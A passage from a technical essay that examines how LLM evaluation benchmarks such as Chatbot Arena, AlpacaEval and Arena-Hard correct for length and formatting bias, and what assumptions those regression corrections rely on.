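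The team also used Arena to help choose the correction. One alternative averaged the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, and its correlation with Arena was 0.95. Another divided the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The team tried several functions and kept the one that performed best, which reached 0.96. They preferred the regression partly because it was easier to interpret and did well when they told models to be brief or wordy, so this was at most mild tuning to Arena. Still, a gap of 0.02 between methods, on 38 models, is weak evidence about which removes more bias.

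A later comparison found a smaller gain. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, compared AlpacaEval with the February 2024 Arena ranking that the original paper had used, with a larger one from August, and with a version of the August ranking that Arena's method had corrected for length:

| Arena ranking | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
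| August 2024 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| August 2024, corrected for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

Against raw votes, the gain shrank from 0.048 to 0.009. In the August rows, raw AlpacaEval also agrees better with raw Arena, and corrected AlpacaEval agrees better with corrected Arena. The formula predicts this pattern if voters are influenced by length. If they weren't, correcting their votes should have made little difference.

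### Correcting both sides

Arena-Hard-Auto is another automatic substitute for Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, used a language model to rate them for qualities such as complexity and required expertise, and sampled 500 demanding ones from 250 topics. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 twice, swapping the order of the answers, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a score. Evaluating one model costs about $20.

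The team also applied Arena's style control to the judge's verdicts. They then compared the corrected scores with an Arena ranking that they had corrected in the same way, and reported 98.6% agreement. Their paper covers three of the four possible combinations, all for the same 20 models and for Arena's harder English prompts:

| Judge's verdicts | Arena votes | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
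|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 98.6% | 0.967 |
| Raw | Corrected | 94.4% | 0.949 |
| Corrected | Corrected | 98.6% | 0.986 |

The agreement figure is supposed to be an average over all pairs of models. A pair counts +1 if both rankings separate the two models with confidence and in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking can't separate them. But the benchmark could separate only about 87% of pairs, so an average that included the zeros could not reach 98.6%. The published figures presumably leave out the undecided pairs. If so, 98.6% and 94.4% would fit one and four conflicts among about 143 pairs, and the whole difference would come from three pairs.

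The Spearman correlations show roughly the same pattern. The rankings typically differ by 1.8 places when only the votes are corrected and by a little under 1 place when both sides are.

Agreement dropped when the team corrected one side and recovered when they corrected both, as the arrows would suggest. The rank correlation in the last row, where both were corrected, was the highest of the three. If the judge and the voters had agreed mainly because both liked length and formatting, removing that preference from both should have left them with little to agree on. They must therefore share something else, probably substance.

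We can't tell from the last row whether the correction removed only style. Suppose the judge and the voters both reward accuracy, completeness and padding, and that completeness and padding make answers longer. Correcting both sets of preferences for length might remove the effects of completeness as well as padding. The two would then agree perfectly because both would reflect only accuracy, even though the corrected score would ignore whether an answer is complete. Agreement would be just as high if the correction had removed only the effect of padding.

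The judge and the voters may also share tastes that the style features don't measure. If both liked confident wording as much as substance, and were otherwise unbiased, their scores would correlate perfectly with each other but only at 0.71 with substance. The benchmark also takes its prompts from the same site as the votes, which makes the comparison fairer but means that high agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of requests.

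The correlation also depends on which models are ranked. On these 20 models, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score correlated at 0.919 with Arena's general English ranking, well below the 0.98 it reached on a different set of 38. A set that includes very weak models is easier to rank, so correlations from different sets of models aren't comparable.

### A chain that ends in raw votes

Once a corrected score is established, other researchers use it as a criterion. Huang and colleagues did this in their reward-calibration study, which aimed to remove length bias from reward models without retraining them. Their method fits a smooth curve of reward against answer length and subtracts the curve's value from each answer's reward. This assumes that longer answers are no better on average, and the method includes a setting that weakens the correction where that assumption fails.

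To see whether the calibrated rewards were useful, they trained chatbots with them. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, and the chatbot learned to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The main test of the result was AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. They also ran eight standard benchmarks with checkable answers, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Two of their four combinations of chatbot and reward model came out as follows:

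| Chatbot and training | Length-controlled win rate | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 23.9 | 62.7 |
| With the original FsfairX reward model | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| With the calibrated FsfairX reward model | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 47.0 | 63.7 |
| With the original GRM reward model | 63.2 | 55.3 |
| With the calibrated GRM reward model | 70.5 | 58.3 |

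The win rate is the evidence for the calibrated rewards, and Arena's ranking is the evidence for the win rate, but nothing in this chain shows that Arena's ranking measures substance. The calibration and the win rate also both correct for length by subtracting its estimated effect.

A high correlation at every link in a chain doesn't guarantee an equally high correlation between its ends. If A correlates at 0.98 with B, and B at 0.98 with C, the correlation between A and C could be as low as 0.92. A third link at 0.98 lowers that minimum to 0.82, and a fourth to 0.70. The 0.98 also came from ranking 38 very different chatbots, whereas this study used the win rate to compare versions of the same chatbot. A measure that separates strong chatbots from weak ones can still misrank two similar versions.

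Calibrated rewards did better than the original ones on both win rate and benchmarks, which is good evidence for the calibration. But compared with the untrained Gemma model, the best version gained 23 points in win rate and lost 5 points on the benchmarks. The researchers suspect that a high learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) made Gemma's benchmark losses worse. Tests of mathematics and knowledge also measure something different from open-ended requests, so the drop doesn't prove that the win rate was wrong, but someone looking only at the win rate would have missed it.

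### Tuning a reward model to Arena

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, made Arena part of the correction. They noticed that reward models scored some chatbots much higher than their Arena ratings would justify. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data.

The method starts with answers from the Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini to 20,000 instructions. The reward model's scores imply one win rate for the Gemma model, and the two models' Arena ratings imply another. The method adds the same constant to all of the Gemma model's rewards so that the first win rate equals the second. It then labels the answer with the higher adjusted reward in each pair as better and trains the reward model on these new labels.

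The researchers measured success by a *mismatch degree*, the gap between the two win rates divided by the larger of the Arena win rate and 1 minus that rate. If Arena implies 40% and the reward model 80%, the mismatch is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Adding the offset brings it to zero for this pair by construction. After retraining, the mismatch also fell in a comparison of 24 chatbots and against two opponent models not used in the tuning.

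That is a fair test of whether the adjustment generalizes, but it shows only that agreement with Arena does. The method treats any departure from the Arena ratings as an error in the reward model, so it can't correct a bias that the ratings contain. The new training labels are consistent with this. Before the adjustment, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, and afterwards only 0.61 times as often. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87, while the ratio for length barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.06.

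Zhu and colleagues also rely on another metric's validation. They say they chose AlpacaEval's 805 questions for their comparison because the dataset has a 98% correlation with Chatbot Arena. But that correlation was measured for length-controlled win rates from a GPT-4 judge, so it isn't evidence that a different reward model's scores on the same questions would also agree with Chatbot Arena.

They also ran tests that don't use Arena. A chatbot trained with the tuned reward model followed 74.5% of instructions on IFEval, a benchmark where a program checks compliance, up from 72.1% before training. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can tell correct answers from subtly wrong ones across several styles, the five tuned models gained an average of 0.7 points.

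The RM-Bench results are less encouraging when split by difficulty. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer is also the more elaborately presented one, and all five reward models improved. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer is more elaborately presented, and three of the five got worse, by 1.2 to 2.3 points. Relying more on style would produce this pattern. The reward model that had most overrated the Gemma model improved on both kinds of comparison, and its scores varied less with style after tuning. Matching Arena more closely seems to have reduced style bias in some reward models and perhaps increased it in others.

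### How far the defense of Arena goes

There are serious reasons to keep using Arena as a criterion. Its voters are real users who ask their own questions, and no panel of experts could cover the same range. Zhao and colleagues criticize its quality controls but still call it one of the most trusted benchmarks in the field. They counted more than two million votes by October 2024 and noted that four popular benchmarks (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and MixEval) all cite their correlation with it.

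Its defenders can also accept that voters have a style bias but argue that it is weaker than a judge model's. If *b* is 0.2, the votes correlate at 0.98 with substance, which is good enough for most purposes. Comparison with votes can also expose faults in a judge that voters don't share. When Li and colleagues compared their judge's ranking with Arena's, GPT-4 Turbo placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than the voters had and four Anthropic models 0.8 places lower. Combining its verdicts with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro's narrowed the gaps. The comparison covered only nine models, but no check of GPT-4 Turbo's own consistency would have revealed a bias toward OpenAI models.

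Adding voters reduces random error, but if the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones, the votes still measure Q + bS, only more precisely.

The argument depends more on the claim that the voters' bias is weak, and the evidence for that claim is incomplete. AlpacaEval's rise in agreement with human votes suggests that the voters' lean was smaller than the judge's, but the voters' lean may still be large. Arena's style control reshuffled the models just below the top, so if that correction is even roughly right, the voters' lean matters near the top of the ranking. Fitting the same style regression to human votes and to a judge's verdicts on the same answers would show more directly which leans further, but not how much of either lean is a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

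The defense is most convincing when Arena is one of several tests and the others don't share its weaknesses. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that edits reward models to reduce their reliance on traits such as length, confidence and flattery. One of its three benchmarks is a set of Arena votes in which the voter's choice conflicts with style, a clever way to get around the voters' average bias. Accuracy rose from 33% to 51% on these votes across five reward models, from 53% to 61% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, and from 67% to 74% on JudgeBiasBench.

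However, a rule that always chose the plainer answer would score perfectly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and probably very well on the selected Arena votes, so both tests reward overcorrection. The researchers guarded against this by limiting how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data. They also had another language model grade chatbots trained with an edited reward model, and it rated their answers about as good as before or slightly better.

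Agreement with Arena works reasonably well as a first screen. Raw votes depend a good deal on substance, so a score that barely correlates with them probably has something wrong with it. Agreement is much less useful for choosing between corrections whose scores correlate with Arena at 0.96 and 0.98. That choice requires a criterion with a style bias smaller than the difference between the two corrected scores, and a high correlation with raw votes can't show that the votes' bias is that small.

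## What must hold for regression to remove only style

If all of a correction's assumptions are true, it doesn't need to be checked against an outside criterion. If the regression separates length and formatting from everything else that wins votes, the corrected ranking is right whether or not it agrees with Arena's raw one. Six assumptions matter most, and they are easier to understand once we know which votes determine a style coefficient.

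### Where a style coefficient comes from

Suppose model A's answers average 700 tokens, model B's average 500, and A wins 60% of their battles. A wins 63% when its answer is 400 tokens longer and 57% when the two answers are equally long. The regression fits a strength for each model, and these strengths account for A's average win rate, so only the rise from 57% to 63% determines the length coefficient. That rise is 0.25 in log-odds for 400 tokens. A's average of 200 extra tokens therefore accounts for about 0.125 of its 0.41 lead, leaving a corrected lead of about 0.28, or a 57% win rate.

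Arena's regression combines such changes from all pairs of models into a single length coefficient, then uses it to adjust each model's score for the length of its typical answers. The coefficient thus comes largely from variation among answers by the same model, but it is used mainly to correct for average differences between models.

Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, splits the style differences into the part that the identities of the two competitors predict and the part left over. The general condition is that some part must be left over, because only that part helps to determine the coefficient. If each model's answers never varied in length, we could not estimate the effect of length from any number of votes.

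Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show what happens when every individual answer has a strength of its own. Let θ be an answer's quality, *x* a style feature such as its length, and *c* the style coefficient. Raising every θ by δx and lowering *c* by δ changes none of the predictions, because the two changes cancel:

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

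In 48 sets of verdicts by real judge models, every value of *c* fit equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. Arena's regression can estimate a coefficient only because it assigns the same strength to all of a model's answers. If a model's longer answers tend to be better than its shorter ones, the length coefficient includes that difference in quality.

Data from the French government's arena show how much the model terms matter. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive French-language votes from the arena and ranked 116 models. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so they measured only the text on the screen when the user voted. Without model terms, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 29.1% higher odds of winning. Adding model terms reduced this figure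 to 11.0%, and reduced the one for average sentence length from 23.7% to 2.3%.

Most of the link between sentence length and winning, then, came from differences between models. The regression rightly leaves out those differences when estimating the coefficient, because models that write long sentences may also be better models. But those differences are also its only evidence of how voters respond to a model's usual style, so the correction relies on the assumption that the coefficient estimated within models also applies between them.

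In the French data, the change in a model's rating after the formatting correction correlated at −0.98 with how heavily the model formatted its answers on average. The correction therefore subtracts a nearly constant number of rating points per unit of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that the adjustment works as designed, but an adjustment can work as designed and still penalize formatting unfairly.

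Voters could dislike a short answer from a model that usually writes long ones, but not mind short answers from a model that is always brief. In the first case, the answer may be a refusal or a misunderstanding, while in the second, the model probably learned to be brief in training.

### Nothing unmeasured affects both style and winning

A refusal is short, has no bullet points and usually loses. A regression without a term for refusals attributes part of that loss to the refusal's length. This gap can be fixed, and Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible feature. Correctness is a bigger problem because a program can't count it.

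A linear example shows the damage. Suppose voters reward correctness and nothing else, so that the margin in each battle equals the difference in correctness between the two answers. Suppose also that when a model's answer is one unit longer than usual relative to its rival's, it is on average 0.5 units more correct, since getting a problem right often takes a few more steps. A regression that includes length but leaves out correctness then gives

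length coefficient = true effect of length + effect of correctness × extra correctness per unit of length = 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The voters don't care about length at all, but the coefficient is 0.5. Now compare two models, one of which explains its answers and so writes one unit more than the other on average:

| Explaining model's lead in correctness | Raw lead | Charge for length | Corrected lead |
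|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the two models are equally correct and the raw ranking ties them, but the correction ranks the one that explains itself lower. In the second row, the correction drops the better model to second place. If these were log-odds, the penalty would be about 87 points on Arena's scale, far more than the gap between the first and tenth models on its text leaderboard.

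The example is linear to keep the arithmetic exact. The numbers would differ somewhat in a logistic regression. As *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, leaving one variable out of a logistic regression can change the coefficient of another even when the two are unrelated.

The correction can also remove too little. Suppose voters do have a length bias of 0.3, but models ramble when they are unsure, so each extra unit of length comes with 0.2 units less correctness. The fitted coefficient is then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the correction leaves two-thirds of the bias in place. Without knowing how length and correctness are correlated, nobody can tell whether a correction removes too much or too little.

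Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "still observational", and they give written-out reasoning as an example of a confounder it may miss.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) corrects for loading time, and this may remove some quality along with style. The votes come from people using the company's own chat application, and slower answers won more often. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but also allows that unobserved confounders may explain the link. Reasoning is an obvious candidate, since models that reason before answering are slower and sometimes better. The versions of Claude with extended thinking did beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh, and some of that drop may have come from penalizing better answers.

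The correction can still help when style and quality are weakly correlated, but it can do harm when the correlation is stronger. Xu and colleagues tested a version of the regression that assumes the two are unrelated. In one experiment, they made the assumption true by building 30 answers from true and false statements and adding empty elaboration to some of them regardless of accuracy. The verdicts of a small Llama model picked out 50% of the five fully correct answers without a correction and 82% with one. In simulations where quality and elaboration rose together, the benefit shrank steadily as their correlation grew, and the correction began to do harm when the correlation passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. On existing datasets, the correction helped with LLMBar, whose pairs include worse answers that look better, and hurt with the summaries in SummEval and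 the chatbot answers in Nectar.

So the assumption doesn't have to be exactly true. But checking whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.6 requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the votes.

### The regression includes every style feature that matters

Style features tend to occur together, so leaving one out changes the coefficients of the others. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the formatting features one at a time, then all five together, and then with length and several measures of language. Each figure is the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation:

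| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column covers the 127,092 votes for which the team had every measurement. On those votes, the bold coefficient was +20.4% before the team added length and language and +11.0% after, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop. The extra bold text would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even match to 54.6% by the first estimate and 52.6% by the second.

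A model's corrected rank also depends partly on which features researchers choose to include in the regression. When the regression included only formatting, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places and GPT-5.3 rose 18. When it included every feature, they moved 48 and 43 places, and 36 of the 116 models moved ten places or more.

Adding every measurable feature to the regression isn't a solution, because some features are hard to call style. In the full regression, vocabulary variety, the share of different words within a moving 50-word window, had the largest positive coefficient. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length. An answer can have a varied vocabulary because it uses many synonyms or because it uses the right technical terms. Zilinskas and colleagues decline to call the measure vocabulary richness,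 since it may reflect how specific an answer is to its topic.

In 2025, Arena had to extend its own list, adding the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a Gemini model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With this *sentiment control*, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also did so 54% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them, which would make the insult part of the answer's substance. The announcement also repeats the warning about unobserved confounders, because cheerful answers might simply be better.

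Nothing suggests that tone is the last feature to add. Humor, flattery and a confident manner could also win votes, and the votes don't show when the list of features is complete. The best available safeguard is to choose the features before seeing the ranking and to publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. Readers can then see how much a model's rank depends on the choice of features, but not which rank is correct.

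### The effects add up and have the right shape

Both standard corrections add the style terms to the log-odds. That would be wrong if, say, bold text helped only in answers that already had headers. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by adding all ten pairwise products of the formatting features to their regression, and the assumption of additive effects held up fairly well. None of the products was significant after they corrected for multiple tests, the original coefficients moved by at most a percentage point, and the regression classified the votes no more accurately. Some of these features are rare, so the test could have missed the effect of a particular combination.

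The shape of the length effect matters more. Suppose the answers in one battle have 400 and 100 tokens, and those in another have 1,500 and 1,200. AlpacaEval's and Scale AI's formulas treat the two gaps as equal because both start from the plain difference of 300. Arena divides that difference by the combined length, which gives 0.6 for the first battle and 0.11 for the second. AlpacaEval's tanh doesn't make this adjustment, since it depends on the size of the gap and not on the length of the answers.

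The French votes support Arena's choice to divide the length difference by the combined length. When length was measured as the plain difference in tokens, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. A single coefficient on the plain difference would therefore correct too much for models that write long answers and too little for those that write short ones. Dividing by the combined length probably reduces this error, though the team didn't test that.

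### One coefficient fits every model, task and voter

Arena uses the same length coefficient for a poem, a tax question and a bug report. But in the French data, the link between style and winning varied with the type of battle. An extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in single-turn battles, where the user voted after one prompt, and 7.4% higher odds in multi-turn battles.

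Suppose a model uses one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals. Correcting with the single-turn coefficient would lower its score by 46 points on Arena's scale, and correcting with the multi-turn coefficient would lower it by 12. The pooled coefficient, +22.3% under the same treatment of extreme values, lowers it by 35 points for both kinds of conversation. Users decide whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different tasks or may have just seen two good answers, so the difference between 46 and 12 doesn't prove that people stop noticing bold text as they read on.

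The coefficient for bold text also ranged from +15.0% for questions about education to +63.7% for politics, though the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. For code blocks, the average of +0.8% combined opposite effects of +13.1% on coding tasks and −6.1% on writing tasks. These task figures are tentative because the team sorted the prompts by keyword and never validated the sorting. Lists were associated with winning among low-rated models (+13.8%) but with losing among high-rated ones (−5.4%). If that pattern is real, correcting with a pooled coefficient lowers the top models' scores for using lists, even though lists were already losing them votes.

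An average coefficient can still be good enough if one model formats more heavily than another by about the same amount on every kind of prompt, and all models get a similar mix of prompts. Overcorrection on some prompts then cancels undercorrection on others. The errors stop cancelling when models adapt their formatting to the prompt. For example, a model that uses bold text only for advice, where it seems to help most, gains more from it than the average coefficient subtracts.

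AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, which could penalize useful length more than padding. Suppose one model writes at length only when a question needs it, and another pads every answer equally. The first model's long answers win because they are better, so its length coefficient is high. The second model's extra length barely predicts when it wins, so its coefficient is lower. If both write more than the baseline on average, the correction could lower the first model's score more.

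Dubois and colleagues worried that a developer could deliberately exploit the omitted-correctness problem by cutting short the answers on which a model does badly. The regression would then attribute the bad results to length and predict that the model would have done well at full length. They added their penalty on large coefficients to prevent this. A shared coefficient is harder to manipulate, since one model contributes only a small part of the data used to estimate it.

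Voters differ between sites as well. Most of Arena's critics worry about a crowd of enthusiasts, so it is useful that Scale AI drew on another population. About 60% of its participants voted three times or fewer. Their median age was 31, nearly nine in ten were college-educated, and 35% of them wrote their prompts in a language other than English. They too favored long and well-formatted answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, before any adjustment for which models had written them. The report gives changes of rank for each correction instead of coefficients:

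| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

This is decent evidence that the preference for longer answers isn't peculiar to Arena. It doesn't justify applying Arena's coefficient to other voters, because Scale AI measures style differently and the effect sizes aren't comparable. A coefficient from one judge model is also a poor guide to another's. Across fifteen judge models, Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for elaborate answers in several cheap models and none in the most capable ones.

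### The models' styles overlap

A corrected score predicts the outcome of battles between answers of equal length and formatting. If two models often produce such answers, real votes support the prediction. If one never writes more than 100 tokens and the other never fewer than 600, they have had no such battle, and the regression extrapolates linearly beyond the data. The result then depends on the shape assumed for the length effect, which matters little when styles overlap.

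AlpacaEval's correction nearly doubled the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's. The evidence for that increase comes mainly from instructions where the model's answers were closest in length to the baseline's, and those instructions may not be typical. The corrected rate also assumes that the model would write just as well at nearly twice its usual length.

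In the extreme case, a model's responses might be longer than the baseline's by the same amount on every instruction. Its own results would then contain no information about the effect of length, and AlpacaEval's penalty would leave most of any length advantage in the model's score. Arena's shared coefficient handles this case better because other models provide the missing variation in length. This works only if length affects every model's results in the same way, which is what a shared coefficient assumes.

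A similar problem arises in testing whether judge models favor chatbots from their own family. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues consider two model families, each with one chatbot and one judge, where every comparison is a tie. The chatbots may be equally good and the judges fair. Or the first chatbot may be better, while its own family's judge marks it down and the other judge favors its own family's chatbot, each by just enough to cancel the difference in quality. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. A judge from a third family, related to neither chatbot, would distinguish them, but more verdicts from the original two judges would not.

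### One number describes a model's strength

If each model has a single Bradley-Terry score, the odds of A beating B and of B beating C determine the odds of A beating C. This is the two-option form of *Luce's axiom*, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Choice theorists have long expected the axiom to fail for near-copies. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares them only on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest.

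Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The team expressed such gaps as a multiplier on the log-odds:

logit P(i beats j) = k × (s_i − s_j)

Here *s* is a model's score, and the multiplier *k* is 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from one lab. A *k* of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also gave multipliers above 1, between 1.15 and 1.24.

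This assumption fails the most clearly of the six, but it does the least harm to the ranking and hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. Most battles are between unrelated models, and allowing for the multipliers moved no model by more than 8 points. Methods that can represent cycles predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores did.

Published scores make contests between a chatbot's new and old versions look closer than they are, which matters especially to a developer deciding whether the new version is better. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes between two versions would give the win rate to within about 3 points, while an estimate from votes against other opponents would stay about 2.5 points off however many votes there were.

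The finding also complicates style correction. In the 2025 votes, similar wording and formatting made verdicts more decisive, and large gaps in length made them less decisive. Style control adds a fixed amount to one side's log-odds but doesn't change the multiplier. When two answers have the same length and formatting, the vote share predicted from the corrected scores might therefore be too close to 50%, though the order of the two models would stay the same.

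### Bias and quality predict the same votes

Tests on the votes can reveal a badly shaped length term or a missing interaction, but they can't show whether a style coefficient reflects bias or quality. Zilinskas and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. Presentation may sway people whatever the content, in which case the correction removes a bias. Or stronger models may organize their answers more clearly because they are stronger, in which case the correction removes part of what makes them good.

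Both explanations, that formatting wins votes and that good models format well, predict a positive coefficient for bold text and lower scores for models that format heavily once the regression adjusts for formatting. Either explanation, or both together, would also fit the correlation between formatting and ratings, which was 0.60 for raw ratings and 0.46 after the correction. The fall in the bold coefficient from +20.4% to +11.0% shows that part of the link between bold text and winning is shared with length and language, but those could just as easily be marks of quality.

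The corrected ranking sometimes looks more sensible. On the French site's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, which fits the expectations of anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model. But it left Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in fourth place while the more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th. Zilinskas and colleagues consider such impressions weak support because the expectations come from earlier opinions and other evaluations. Their own comparison with capability benchmarks was inconclusive.

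More votes of the same kind would make the coefficients more precise but wouldn't help us tell which explanation is right. For that we need answers that differ in presentation but have the same content, which ordinary battles between different models don't provide.

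## Tests that need no outside criterion

An experimenter can restyle an existing answer without changing its content, then check whether the score changes. The experimenter needs to know that the restyling made the answer neither better nor worse, but not how good the answer is.

### Invariance and validity

A score is *invariant* to style if it stays the same when only the style changes. It is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A valid measure of substance has to be invariant to style, but invariance is not enough, because a benchmark that gave every model 50% would also be invariant.

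A fair test therefore also needs a change that should move the score. *Judging the Judges* used both kinds of change. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In 25 others, a program cut a full answer from an average of 485 words to 182. A good judge model should rate the short and expanded answers equally but prefer the full answers to the cut ones, so a judge that called every pair a tie would pass only the first test.

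These tests can expose a fault that agreement with human preferences doesn't show. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the uncut answer all 25 times, but it also leaned toward the expanded answers by 0.24 (the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter). When it had to reason step by step, score each answer on a rubric and judge the pair in both orders, its agreement with human preferences rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest in the study, but its lean toward expanded answers also rose, to 0.36. On 50 pairs, that increase in the lean is only a few verdicts, so it may be due to chance.

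### AlpacaEval's verbosity test

Dubois and colleagues ran six models with their standard prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives each win rate in percent, raw → corrected:

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
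| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

Changing one line in the prompt could move the baseline's raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The normalized standard deviation, which Dubois and colleagues use to measure the spread across the three prompts relative to the size of the scores, fell from about 25% to 10%.

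A score can vary less by that measure without losing any length bias. Claude 2.1's raw score under the verbose prompt is 2.7 times its score under the concise one, and the correction reduces this ratio to 1.7. Moving every raw win rate halfway to 50% would reduce it to 1.3. That would look like a better correction, but the ranking would not change, and a verbose prompt would still move a model past the same rivals.

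A better check is to count how often a model overtakes another when it alone switches from the standard prompt to the verbose one. The length correction does well on this check. In the raw scores, Claude 2.1 passes both Mixtral and the June 2023 GPT-4, and that version of GPT-4 passes Mixtral. In the corrected scores, only Claude 2.1 passes another model, beating GPT-4 by 0.1 points.

A more serious objection is that these prompts change an answer's content as well as its length. A model told to be concise may leave out an explanation the reader needed, and a model told to give detail may add a useful example, so some of the change in score may be deserved. In Hu and colleagues' length-matched comparison, detailed answers still did much better with human readers than concise ones, so identical scores for the two would have been wrong.

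The baseline's corrected score gains only 1.6 points under the verbose prompt but loses 8.1 under the concise one. The loss could be length bias that the correction didn't remove, or a fair penalty for missing content. The verbosity test can't distinguish the two, so a correction that reduced the variation to zero might be worse than one that left it at 10%.

### Truncation and the choice between corrections

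Dubois and colleagues also tried the cheat that their penalty on large length coefficients is meant to prevent. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate of this truncated set was 3.7%. Without the penalty, the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, slightly above Claude 2.1's normal corrected score. With the penalty, it predicted 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate but well below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 19.3%.

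They then compared the raw and length-controlled win rates with two alternatives. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the length difference, and the length-balanced win rate averages the rates for longer and shorter answers.

| Method | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
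| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced method fails the truncation test because it gives long and short answers equal weight, however few there are of either. If a few untruncated long answers win nearly 90% of the time and hundreds of truncated ones almost never win, the average is still about 45%.

Which of the other three is best depends on how much each test counts. One way to see this is to combine the two columns into a single penalty, where lower is better:

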